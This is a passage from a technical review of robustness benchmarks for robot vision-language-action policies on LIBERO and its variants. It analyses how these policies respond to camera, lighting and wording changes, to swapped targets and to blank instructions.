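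Most of these are condition changes, but moving the target is a layout change. Changing the arm's starting pose is borderline, because the soup stays in place but the arm needs a different path to reach it.

The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the ten policies. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that generates compressed action tokens, and UniVLA is a VLA model that learned part of its action representation from video. The last row gives the average loss, in percentage points, across all ten.

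| Policy | Original | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
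| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| Average loss | | 62.1 | 60.1 | 25.3 | 29.6 | 23.1 | 39.8 | 29.7 |

Calling any of these policies robust makes little sense without naming the disturbance. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 59.7% when the camera moved, but only to 92.4% with new backgrounds. π0 kept most of its success under altered lighting but almost none from a new starting pose. A policy's score under ordinary conditions also does not reliably predict how much it will lose. π0-FAST scored nearly ten points below UniVLA under ordinary conditions but 62 points above it under camera changes.

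The sensitivity to starting pose fits the earlier point about compounding errors, since the arm begins in a position that no demonstration covers.

Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest, which understates some of them. The camera could be moved to twice its normal distance from the scene and swung around it by large angles. The layout column also combines two quite different tests, adding objects and moving the target. For π0, UniVLA and three other policies, adding objects reduced performance only a little, while moving the target reduced it a lot.

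The final benchmark is harder than a random sample of such changes would be. According to the supplement to *LIBERO-Plus* (2026), in the version published at the computer-vision conference CVPR, the team generated 14,000 candidate tests, removed those that all or most of the models solved, and balanced the rest, leaving 10,030. This makes the benchmark better at telling policies apart, but the overall score doesn't estimate how often a robot would fail in any particular kitchen.

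Scores on LIBERO-Plus have improved since 2025, when OpenVLA-OFT's total was 69.6%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the model ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of ordinary LIBERO trials and, with no additional training, 80.03% of LIBERO-Plus trials. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), which compares openly available policies, the best LIBERO-Plus average was 85.31%. The gap between LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus scores has narrowed, but these policies still fail in 15% to 20% of LIBERO-Plus trials, several times the rate that ordinary LIBERO scores would suggest.

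### What the wrist camera contributes

OpenVLA-OFT receives images from one camera overlooking the table and another on the robot's wrist. Fei and colleagues trained a version without the wrist camera, and it succeeded in 95.3% of ordinary trials, nearly as many as the original. When the overview camera was moved, its success rate fell to 16.8%, compared with 59.7% for the original. Altered light lowered its success rate by 27 points, compared with 11 for the original.

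Fei and colleagues then replaced the camera images with black frames. When they blacked out both cameras, success fell almost to zero, which suggests that the policies weren't just replaying memorised movements without using the images. When they blacked out only the overview camera, three policies still scored 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3%. They conclude that the wrist camera supplies close-range information about shape and contact, which lighting changes barely affect.

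That seems right for the final grasp, but it is less clear how the arm got close enough for the wrist camera to be useful. Objects in the ordinary LIBERO test start almost exactly where they did in training, so a policy could move the gripper to the right area along a memorised route and need the camera only at the end.

The wrist camera also had an advantage in the camera test, because LIBERO-Plus moves only the overview camera. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* varies which cameras it disturbs from case to case. With fixed camera offsets, the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera did better, averaging 65% across the four suites, compared with 15% for the version with one. When an obstruction hid the target from the overview camera, however, the version with the wrist camera scored 66% and the version without it scored 2%. A second camera probably helps when it is left undisturbed, but adds another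 source of error when it is disturbed.

### Changes before and during a trial

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) is the most recent broad evaluation. It has 22 changes that take effect before the robot starts and 20 that take effect while it is working. The changes during the task include moving the receptacle while the arm is carrying an object, briefly hiding the target, freezing camera frames, repeating old commands and restating the instruction. The benchmark tests 17 policies on eight LIBERO tasks, two from each suite. Nine of the policies appear below, in order of their scores under ordinary conditions. MolmoAct2 and X-VLA are VLA models, and Cosmos Policy is a world-action model.

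| Policy | Ordinary trials | Changed before the start | Changed during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| X-VLA | 95.0 | 61.2 | 66.0 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 90.4 | 60.0 | 63.9 |
| OpenVLA | 64.6 | 33.9 | 36.4 |

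Across all 17 policies, changes during the trial lowered performance by 26.5 points on average, and changes before it by 32.1. The two sets contain different disturbances, so these averages don't show that changes during a trial are easier to handle. Where the benchmark tests the same kind of change at both times, either can be harder. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of trials when the receptacle had moved before the start and 29.2% when it moved during the trial. For camera changes, its success rate was 6.3% when the change came before the start and 60.8% when it came during the trial.

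The rankings also change. FastWAM beat π0.5 by 4.5 points in ordinary trials but trailed it by 10.8 points when the conditions changed before the trial began. Eight tasks are a small sample, so a gap of a few points may not mean much, but the 10.8-point gap has an identifiable source. When noise, blur or similar faults degraded the images throughout a trial, FastWAM averaged about 10% and π0.5 about 92%. However, π0.5 failed every trial with a fixed camera offset.

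Some of the worst results came from a test of timing, which imposes a fixed delay or changes the rate at which the robot executes or updates its actions. Fifteen of the 17 policies succeeded in at most 5% of these trials, while X-VLA succeeded in 71.7% and LingBot-VA in 86.7%. A benchmark that varied only lighting, backgrounds and wording would have missed these failures.

Policies might fail after a surprise because they don't make use of what the cameras then show. To test this, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compares trials with live images and trials in which the policy keeps receiving the last image from before the event. The freeze lasts one-eighth as long as a normal run. If S₁ is the success rate with the disturbance and S₀ the rate without it, the measure is

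G = (S₁,live − S₁,frozen) − (S₀,live − S₀,frozen).

G is positive if live images help more after a disturbance than in an ordinary run, and negative if they help less, though they may still help. When the target moved during the approach, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of trials with live images and none with frozen ones. Without the disturbance, it succeeded in 97.1% with live images and 45.6% with frozen ones. Live images therefore added 5.4 points with the disturbance and 51.5 without it, so G is −46.1 points. A policy that succeeds in only 5.4% of trials can't lose more than 5.4 points when its images freeze, so a large negative G is almost certain whenever the policy fails nearly every disturbed trial even with live images.

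All five policies in this test had a negative average G, from −4.1 points for π0.5 to −19.8 for OpenVLA-OFT. But when the object in the gripper ended up back on the table, π0.5 recovered in 65.3% of trials with live images and 19.4% with frozen ones, which is good evidence that it was responding to the new images. When an obstacle appeared in the arm's path, success rates were lower with live images than with frozen ones, at 21.1% versus 41.3% for π0.5 and 9.0% versus 50.0% for Cosmos Policy. Perhaps the unfamiliar image disrupted these policies more than the obstacle blocked the arm.

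Taking new images more often did not reliably help either. Averaged over five disturbances, the policies succeeded in 21.6% of trials when they carried out a whole action chunk before the next image, 24.1% when they carried out half, and 19.2% when they carried out an eighth.

Real disturbances often come together, and separate tests can understate their effect. Fei and colleagues measured this by running OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each pair of changes. Write s₀₀ for the ordinary success rate, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the rates with one change or the other, and s₁₁ for the rate with both. Their measure is a covariance among successful trials, which simplifies to

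(s₀₀s₁₁ − s₁₀s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)².

The measure is zero if each of the two changes removes the same share of successes whether or not the other is present. For a policy that scores 97% normally and 80% under either blur or dim light, the measure is zero if the policy scores 80 × 80 / 97, or about 66%, under both, and negative if it scores lower. Fei and colleagues found consistently negative values, so two changes together generally lowered success more than their separate effects would predict.

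*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a much larger drop when changes are combined. Five policies scored between 70% and 88% when the opening of a container became tighter and its position changed, and between 87% and 99% when an object changed colour. With the container and colour changes together, all five scored between 9% and 13%. I would be cautious about this result, if only because that range includes 12.5%, which is exactly one task in eight.

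 Such different policies would all land near that figure if the combined scene had made the other seven tasks close to impossible.

### Why rewording often costs so little

Rewording the instructions was among the changes that affected scores least in both benchmarks. In LIBERO-Plus, it lowered scores less on average than any other change except new backgrounds, even though some of the rewordings were bizarre, such as "the flat surface used for holding food" for a plate. In LIBERO-Pro2.0, π0.5 scored 93.3% with and without rewording.

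Fei and colleagues considered three explanations for why rewording the instructions lowered scores so little. The policies might understand language well enough to cope, pick out a few keywords and ignore the rest, or hardly use the instruction at all. Fei and colleagues thought the keyword explanation unlikely, because rewordings that replaced the keywords also lowered scores only slightly. They favoured the last explanation after separate tests in which they removed the instruction or changed its goal. Because they distrusted the rewording scores, they left rewording out of their experiments on combined changes.

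By contrast, all seven policy configurations tested in *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had lower success rates when instructions were paraphrased, with drops of 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points. The benchmark contains 4,092 paraphrases for the Goal suite, where only the instruction identifies the task. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, a VLA model, fell from 98.8% to 76.0%, π0.5 from 97.6% to 71.4%, and VLA-Adapter, a much smaller model, from 98.2% to 46.3%.

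The benchmark varies the words for the action and the words for the object separately, so it can measure the effect of each. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 90.0% of trials when the paraphrase kept the object's name and 41.7% when it used a synonym, such as "range" for "stove". Indirect requests also lowered success. The average across policies was 82.7% when the wording of the action stayed the same and about 48% when the request became a question or a hint. Some of those failures are understandable because a hint such as "The stove is still off" is not obviously an instruction.

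Kim, Kim and colleagues also compared the arm's path in each failed trial with the average successful path for that task. Depending on the policy, between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures strayed further from that average than any successful trial did. This suggests that the arm usually started the wrong task rather than doing the right one badly, although aimless movement could also take it that far from the average path.

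A plain success rate gives the same credit for "Carefully turn on the stove" as for a paraphrase that changes every important word. Kim, Kim and colleagues therefore define the distance between an instruction and its paraphrase as

D = 1 − ½(K + T),

where K measures how similar the keywords are in meaning and T how similar the sentences are in grammatical structure. Their score, PRIDE, weights each success by D. It lowers π0.5 from 71.4% to 65.4% and VLA-Adapter from 46.3% to 36.1%, a larger relative fall, which means that more of VLA-Adapter's successes came on easy paraphrases.

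Newer models do better. *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports 81.1% for a small policy that processes language separately from producing actions, though its score still drops 10.3 points when instructions are reworded. The paper tested each paraphrase once instead of five times. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, the model with the best LIBERO-Para score, 82.24%, came third on LIBERO-Plus, while the LIBERO-Plus leader came fourth on LIBERO-Para.

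Much of the disagreement between the benchmarks comes from the tasks they use. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the same policies with the same kind of paraphrase on all four LIBERO suites. Rewording measurably hurt OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 only on Goal, by 10.4 and 7.2 points. LIBERO-Plus averages over all four suites, so it dilutes any loss on Goal with results from scenes where a policy can largely infer the task without the instruction.

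The paraphrases also differ. Those of Li and colleagues keep every reference to an object, whereas LIBERO-Para's often replace them, which probably explains why OpenVLA-OFT lost about 33 points on LIBERO-Para but 10 on theirs. According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 2,963 of LIBERO-Para's 4,092 paraphrases change the wording of both the action and the object, so its average mostly reflects paraphrases that change both.

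Checking that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning is hard. All 240 of Li and colleagues' paraphrases had passed a language model's check, but one of the researchers judged that 78 of them changed the task. When the analysis included only the paraphrases that passed the researcher's check, every estimated drop in performance stayed within its original margin of error.

The contrast between suites is greater when the instructions are translated. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) reports that switching to Spanish instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 0.6 points on the Object suite and 86.7 on Goal. Across nine foreign languages, its Goal scores ranged from 6.4% to 15.2%, roughly what it would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random. The policy is unlikely to have understood Spanish on one suite but not the other, so it could probably do without the instructions on the Object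 suite.

The results depend on the policy as well as the suite. Li and colleagues found that the original OpenVLA lost between 15.6 and 38.0 points on every suite, including those where the scene largely identifies the task. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports that adding two neutral words, such as "perhaps" and "otherwise", to instructions in the Object suite lowered the scores of two versions of SmolVLA, a small VLA model, by 31.8 and 76.0 points. The scores of six other models changed by at most 4.5 points. Those words name no object, direction or action, so a large loss from rewording doesn't prove that a policy was following the meaning of the original sentence. The unfamiliar string of words may simply have disrupted its movements.

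A small loss is just as ambiguous. On Goal, it is evidence that the policy tolerates new wording to some extent, because a policy can't succeed consistently there without the instruction. On the other suites, the policy could equally be ignoring the instruction.

### How an average can hide a failure

In the earlier worked example, averaging made the shortcut policy look only somewhat worse than the grounded one, but it can also hide such a difference completely. Suppose a benchmark again contains nine condition changes and one goal change, and policy A passes each condition change 90% of the time but succeeds at the new goal only 5% of the time. Its average is (9 × 90 + 5) / 10, or 81.5%. Policy B can have the same average if it handles the condition changes less well but nearly always follows the new instruction.

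| | Each of nine condition changes | One goal change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 5% | 81.5% |
| Policy B | 80% | 95% | 81.5% |

The average also gives developers a poor incentive. Raising policy A's score on the condition changes from 90% to 95% would add 4.5 points to the average, whereas raising its success at the new goal from 5% to 45% would add only 4.

This combination of strengths and weaknesses is plausible. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* introduces another benchmark built on LIBERO and reports that high-scoring models kept the same behaviour when a change in meaning called for a different one, yet failed after trivial changes to the surroundings. Separate scores for each disturbance are more useful than a total, mainly as a guide to what to test next. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), which runs each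 model through 200 ordinary and 13,200 altered trials, uses its results this way. For example, it treats a weakness specific to language as a reason to examine how the model processes instructions.

The total score on LIBERO-Plus can hide a complete failure to handle reworded instructions in the Goal suite, where wording matters most. Only 410 of the benchmark's 10,030 tests reword an instruction in that suite, so a policy that failed all of them would lose at most about four percentage points.

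## Experiments that keep the scene and change the request

Researchers have tested whether the instruction determines what a policy does by running real versions of the earlier worked example, in which the scene stays the same and the request changes.

### How the test works

One of the ten scenes in LIBERO's Object suite contains alphabet soup, tomato sauce, milk, butter, cream cheese and salad dressing, and every demonstration in that scene puts the soup in the basket. The researcher resets the simulator so that the objects, cameras and arm are where they would be in a normal trial, then replaces "alphabet soup" in the instruction with "tomato sauce" and changes the success predicate to match. The researcher then runs the policy and records which object the gripper goes for and whether the sauce ends up in the basket. The policy's input differs from that of a normal trial by only two words,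 so if it still goes for the soup, it must be using something other than the instruction to determine the task.

The sauce has to be visible and within reach, or the policy would have no fair chance. *InstructMove* (2026), which presents a pick-and-place benchmark, gives a general rule for scenes in which a policy can't do without the text. If G is the set of plausible goals in the scene, g* the requested goal and l the instruction, then

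|G| ≥ 2, g* ∈ G, and only g* matches l.

The soup scene satisfies this rule, since any of the six items could go in the basket, but ordinary training undermines it by demonstrating only one of them. This supports InstructMove's approach of generating training demonstrations, as well as test scenes, in which the text is necessary.

The Object suite suits the test well because its ten scenes draw on the same ten groceries. In Jiang and colleagues' list of scenes, every other grocery in the soup scene is the trained target of another scene. The policy has therefore already been trained on the instruction "pick up the tomato sauce and place it in the basket", with 50 demonstrations, and only the pairing of that instruction with the soup scene is new.

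The tests in *ManipScope* (2026) record which object the robot displaces first, so each trial counts for at most one object. They also include runs with an empty instruction, which are a useful baseline because a policy may sometimes knock into the sauce whatever the request, much as the CoinRun agent ran into coins.

### Familiar scenes with new requests

Fei and colleagues ran a version of this test on the Object suite as part of LIBERO-Plus, changing the target in both the instruction and the success predicate. Success at the new task fell almost to zero, with an especially steep drop for OpenVLA-OFT. In the examples they give, the robot did the old task instead. When asked for butter, it put the soup in the basket, and when asked for tomato sauce, it put the butter there. They don't report how often the robot did the old task.

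Fang and colleagues measured that rate with LIBERO-CF, a benchmark they released in February 2026. It assigns new, feasible tasks to LIBERO's scenes and has four suites:

- **CF-Spatial** (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only part of the background in training.
- **CF-Object** (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the one that training paired with the scene.
- **CF-Long** (10 tasks) gives instructions with several stages and new targets.
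- **CF-OOD** (15 tasks) asks for objects that the fine-tuning data did not contain.

They tested four policies, with 50 trials per task. The table gives percentages averaged over the four suites. The first column is the grounding rate and the third is the original-target rate, both judged by contact.

| Policy | Touched requested object | Completed new task | Touched original target | Completed old task |
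|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 13.8 | 56.1 | 39.3 |

Every policy completed the task it had been trained on in that scene far more often than the new task it was given. π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the old one in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT almost never completed the new task.

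The averages hide large differences between suites. X-VLA has the best average for completing new tasks, but it completed 47.6% of them on CF-Long and none on CF-Object. π0.5 touched the requested object in 51.6% of trials on CF-Long, 39.3% on CF-Spatial, 20.7% on CF-OOD and 11.4% on CF-Object. Oddly, π0.5 did better on CF-OOD, where the objects were missing from its fine-tuning data, than on CF-Object. The suites also differ in other ways, but an unfamiliar target is evidently not the main obstacle.

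Besides choosing the wrong object, π0.5 failed at the new task after more than half of its contacts with the requested object. When it touched the original target, it nearly always completed the old task. Some of these failed contacts with the requested object may have been accidental. In others, the policy probably chose correctly but had not learned a movement for that object in that place.

Fang and colleagues then removed the original target from the CF-Spatial scenes and gave the same new instructions. If the policies simply couldn't understand or carry out the requests, removing the target should have made little difference.

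| Policy | Touched requested object | After removal | Completed new task | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8 | 31.9 | 1.1 | 14.4 |
| π0 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 34.4 | 51.1 |
| π0.5 | 39.3 | 68.5 | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| Average | 39.0 | 64.4 | 20.0 | 40.0 |

Removing the familiar object doubled average success, but only to 40%, so it did not solve the whole problem. The increase implies that in many of the original failures, the policy could do the new task but went to the familiar object instead. Contacts with the right object may have increased partly because, with one fewer object on the table, a policy that reaches for whatever remains will touch the right one more often. That is less likely to explain π0.5's extra completed tasks, which also require the right destination.

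### World-action models and physical robots

In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues extended the test to world-action models. They tested two VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, all fine-tuned on LIBERO. They asked for each of the five items other than the trained target in each of the ten Object scenes, giving 50 new pairings of scene and request. They also tested the two VLA models in six physical scenes, asking for items from one set of six, arranged in different layouts. In the table, "Went for" follows their looser criterion, which doesn't require contact. All values are percentages.

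| Setting | Policy | Went for requested object | Completed new task | Went for original target | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Physical | π0.5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
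| Physical | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

In simulation, the robot went to the original target in between 86.5% and 98.3% of trials. Among world-action models, FastWAM never completed the new task, and LingBot-VA, which predicts video at run time, completed it in 1.3% of trials. One might have hoped for better from these models, since a model that has learned to predict the outcome of an instruction should connect "tomato sauce" with a picture of the sauce in the basket.

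π0.5 followed the new request most often. When it went for the requested object in simulation, it usually completed the task, so its main difficulty there was choosing the object, not handling it. Fang and colleagues' result for the same model on CF-Object is similar, with contact in 11.4% of trials, although they found a lower success rate of 5.8%. Two teams using different measures therefore agree that π0.5 goes for the requested grocery in roughly one trial in eight or nine.

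The physical results make the simulator an unlikely explanation. All the physical percentages correspond to whole numbers of trials out of 120, which suggests that each policy had at least 120 trials. If each had exactly 120, π0.5 put the requested item in the basket seven times and the old one 89 times. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the trials cover only six layouts and one form of instruction.

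### Do the policies ignore language?

Fei and colleagues concluded that policies tend to ignore instructions completely. Target replacement alone can't confirm this, because a policy could react to the new words without going for the object they name. A stricter test makes the instruction useless and scores the policy on the original task. A policy that ignored language completely would do as well as before.

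Fang and colleagues gave policies no instruction. Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a sentence built at random from templates and word lists, like "The trophy fell off the volcano and landed on the cake". The table gives success rates (%) on the original task. With normal instructions, all of these policies scored above 92% on every suite, except π0, which scored 85.2% on Long.

| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
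|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | blank | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0 | blank | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
| π0.5 | blank | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| π0.5 | random sentence | 66.4 | 64.9 | 11.7 | 78.6 |
| GR00T N1.7 | random sentence | 53.2 | 52.8 | 4.0 | 59.6 |
| FastWAM | random sentence | 37.4 | 87.0 | 4.8 | 47.6 |
| LingBot-VA | random sentence | 75.2 | 49.2 | 12.0 | 79.8 |

The Goal scores drop sharply because the ten tasks share one scene, so a policy without a usable instruction can only guess which task to do. OpenVLA-OFT's 10.0% is what we would expect from a policy that completes one of the ten tasks in nearly every trial, whichever one was requested. π0's 3.4% suggests that it often completed none of them.

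On Object, where the scene identifies the task, OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.2% with a blank instruction and 98.4% with a normal one. Fei and colleagues describe it as a policy that disregards language, which is a fair description of its behaviour on Object.

It isn't fair to say that OpenVLA-OFT ignores its instructions in general. Fei and colleagues also tested it with blank instructions and reported a significant drop only on Long, which conflicts with the 10.0% success rate that Fang and colleagues found on Goal. The 10.0% is much easier to believe, because the Goal tasks share a scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. When Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of the Object tests but only 53.2% of the Goal tests, a difference that would make no sense if the policy ignored the words.

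Removing the instruction affected the other policies even where the scene should have been enough to identify the task. π0.5 fell from 98.2% to 56.6% on Object when the instruction was blank. It seems more likely that the unfamiliar input disturbed its movements than that it needed the words to identify the object. If it used the words that way, it should have gone for the sauce when Jiang and colleagues asked for sauce, but it mostly went for the original target. Neutral extra words may also have disturbed SmolVLA's movements.

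Random nouns lowered scores less than random sentences did. Jiang and colleagues replaced the object names in the instructions with unrelated words such as "volcano" and left the rest unchanged. π0.5 still scored 99.0% on Spatial, 96.6% on Object and 94.2% on Long, but 81.5% on Goal. FastWAM was more sensitive, falling to 73.6% on Spatial and 49.0% on Goal.

These scores probably overstate how well the policies do without object names. For LIBERO, the procedure replaced only words on a list of 45 objects, which includes "basket" and "sauce" but not "milk", "ketchup" or "stove". So "pick up the milk and place it in the basket" still names its target, and "turn on the stove" doesn't change at all. The procedure also leaves verbs in place, so a policy could still distinguish opening something from picking something up.

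The target-replacement trials, where the instructions were sensible and familiar, give better evidence of sensitivity to language. π0.5 normally completes 98.2% of Object tasks. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a different item, it went for the old one in 86.5% of trials but completed the old task in only 69.5%. LingBot-VA's success at the old task fell from 99.6% to 84.4%. The new instructions made the policies worse at the old task without making them do the new one. On CF-Spatial, Fang and colleagues found that π0.5's grasps clustered around the familiar object under the training instruction. Under a new instruction, the grasps spread over both the familiar and requested objects, and with no instruction they returned mainly to the familiar one.

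These experiments show that policies make some use of language. Words affect how well the policies move, and on Goal they determine which of ten practised tasks the robot does. But the words often fail to determine the target when a familiar scene suggests another one. Jiang and colleagues could identify the newly requested object from activity inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, so this failure can occur even when the model has encoded which object was requested.

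### Training without one of the inputs

Blanking the instruction at test time removes information, but it also gives the policy an input it has never seen, so either could cause a drop in success. Training a separate policy without instructions avoids the unfamiliar input. *LangForce* (2026) makes this comparison on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark. A policy trained only on images succeeded in 44.6% of trials, against 47.8% for one trained with instructions as well. Instructions added about three percentage points, presumably because the policy could usually infer the task from the scene.

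Navigation researchers made the same comparison years earlier. In *Shifting the Baseline* (2019), Thomason, Gordon and Bisk trained navigation and question-answering agents with some of their inputs missing. They found that these agents did surprisingly well, and recommended that researchers report such baselines alongside their full systems. A single-input baseline tests the benchmark more than the policy. If an image-only policy nearly matches the full one, a high score on the benchmark doesn't show that the full policy uses language, though it may.

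RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots, seems to fall somewhere in between. FastWAM succeeded in 91.9% of ordinary trials there and, in Jiang and colleagues' tests, in 51.0% with a random sentence in place of the instruction. Guessing among 50 tasks could not produce that score, so the scenes must reveal a good deal about the task. The benchmark also has a randomised version that varies textures, clutter, lighting, table height and camera position. FastWAM still scored 91.8% with those changes, but only 38.8% when they were combined with a random sentence. Its robustness to the changed scenes therefore depended on having a normal instruction, which a reader could not tell from the 91.8% alone.

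### Positions, destinations and order

Replacing one grocery with another tests only one kind of request. A person might also ask the robot to pick up the cup on the left, put the same cup in a different place, or do two steps in the opposite order. Fang and colleagues tried all of these with π0.5 on a physical arm. For most scenes they recorded 20 demonstrations of one task and one of each of two alternatives, then ran ten trials per instruction. They moved the objects between trials, so the scene wasn't strictly fixed, unlike in LIBERO.

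The policy distinguished drinks cans well. After 20 demonstrations with Coke, it went for the Sprite in all ten trials when asked for it, and for the Fanta in nine of ten. It did much worse with three identical white cups, where only position identified the target. It had practised mainly with the middle cup, and it went for that cup in eight of ten trials when asked for the left one and in seven of ten when asked for the right. A policy can evidently follow a new request that depends on an object's appearance and still fail when the request depends on its position.

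Changing the destination produced a different kind of failure. The main task was to stack cups, and the alternatives were to put a cup on a plate or in a basket. π0.5 often moved toward the requested place, but it succeeded in only two of ten trials for each alternative. It sometimes put the cup in the wrong place even when given the instruction it had been trained on most.

In another scene, the robot had practised putting an apple on a tray and then a banana. When asked to start with the banana, it often started with the apple. When asked for only the apple, it frequently added the banana. An ordinary success predicate can easily miss this second mistake, because if it requires only that the apple be on the tray, the trial ends as a success before the robot reaches for the banana.

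Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, tested π0.5 by keeping the tabletop layout fixed and varying the meaning of the instructions along four dimensions. Their benchmark includes many of the objects and destinations that LIBERO's usual tasks do not use. Training on additional demonstrations raised π0.5's success rate from 0% to 90% when the training covered a single task and from 0% to 28% when it covered many.

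The 90% success rate shows that the robot could learn the required movements, so the initial zero wasn't due to an impossible grasp or an unreachable object. It is weaker evidence about language, because a policy trained on one task can usually succeed without using the instruction. The low 28% success rate is more informative about language, because with many tasks in the same layout, the policy has to use the instruction to choose among them.

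### Is the test fair?

Fine-tuning on LIBERO's Object suite does not train a policy to use the instruction, so it seems harsh to penalise the policy for learning what its demonstrations contained. On this view, the failures result from narrow data and are weak evidence about what VLA models can do.

This objection is partly right. The same policies choose correctly among ten practised tasks in the Goal suite, so their design doesn't prevent them from using instructions. The LIBERO results describe policies after a particular kind of fine-tuning, so it would be a mistake to apply the 13.2% or 86.5% figures to a policy trained with many requests per scene.

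The test may still be fair. Fang and colleagues reply that nobody can anticipate every task a user will want, and that large-scale pretraining is supposed to help a policy generalise beyond a small set of fine-tuning tasks. Some of their physical trials support the idea that pretraining provides useful abilities. π0.5 picked up a Rubik's Cube in five of ten trials and a basketball in six, although its fine-tuning included no demonstrations of either object. In four of the five failures with the cube, the robot reverted to the familiar task of picking up a cup. Narrow fine-tuning had apparently preserved the robot's ability to pick up the cube but made it less likely to do so when asked.

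The request in the Object suite is also modest. The policy has practised with the item and seen the exact sentence, and a person who had learned the ten tasks would have no trouble recombining them. A policy that can't may still be useful in a factory where each station has one job, but it is a poor choice for a home, where people will ask for different things from the same table.

Another way to meet the objection is to test policies in scenes where they received no fine-tuning. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, April 2026) did this with 120 simulated tabletop tasks. The policies had trained on DROID, a large collection of recordings from physical robots, and not on the simulated scenes, so none could have memorised which task went with which scene. With ten trials per task, π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of trials, π0-FAST in 15.5%, GR00T N1.6 in 7.2% and π0 in 5.0%.

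Requests involving spatial relations were among the harder ones. π0.5 completed 21.0% of trials on the 29 spatial tasks, compared with 43.8% on tasks with conjunctions such as "and" or "or", and 65.7% on counting tasks. The counting tasks are probably easier for reasons other than counting, since even the weakest policy in the comparison succeeded in 22.9% of trials on them, but only 3.4% overall. π0.5's score on these tasks therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it can count.

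π0.5 also did worse when Yang and colleagues described the same tasks less precisely, with its score falling from 28.0% to 15.3%. By contrast, it succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials under various lighting changes on two simple tasks that involved putting a banana in a bowl. Those two tasks are much easier than most of the 120, so the comparison isn't exact. But someone who had tested only the banana tasks under different lighting would have greatly overestimated the policy.

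RoboLab therefore weakens the claim that narrow fine-tuning explains all failures at new requests, since policies without such fine-tuning also often fail at them. It doesn't isolate the effect of language as cleanly as target replacement does, because a failed trial could result from a misunderstood instruction, a poor grasp or the difference between simulated images and the real ones in the training data. π0.5 averaged 0.43 out of 1 for partial progress, well above its 28.0% success rate, so it often completed some of the required steps.

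Yang and colleagues also log each time the gripper picks up a wrong object, which reveals mistakes that a success rate does not show. In one trial counted as a success, the robot also put an unrequested orange in the bin. The log shows that the robot took the orange, but not whether it misunderstood the request or mistook the orange for something else.

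## Experiments that keep the request and rearrange or recombine the task

A policy that switches correctly between soup and sauce may still have learned only where each one usually stands. Researchers test for this with layout changes, which move the objects but keep the request. They also ask for new combinations of what the policy has learned separately, such as two familiar steps in a row. Zhou and colleagues included both kinds of test in LIBERO-PRO, released in October 2025.

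### Displaced, replaced and missing targets

One of LIBERO's Object tasks is to put the salad dressing in the basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the arm reached for the usual spot and grasped at the air. They present these as examples and don't report how often each behaviour occurred.

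Neither test has a right answer, because the instruction names something that isn't there and no demonstration covers a case where the robot should do nothing. The tests still help show what triggers the movement, since the policy evidently reaches for the bottle even when it isn't there.

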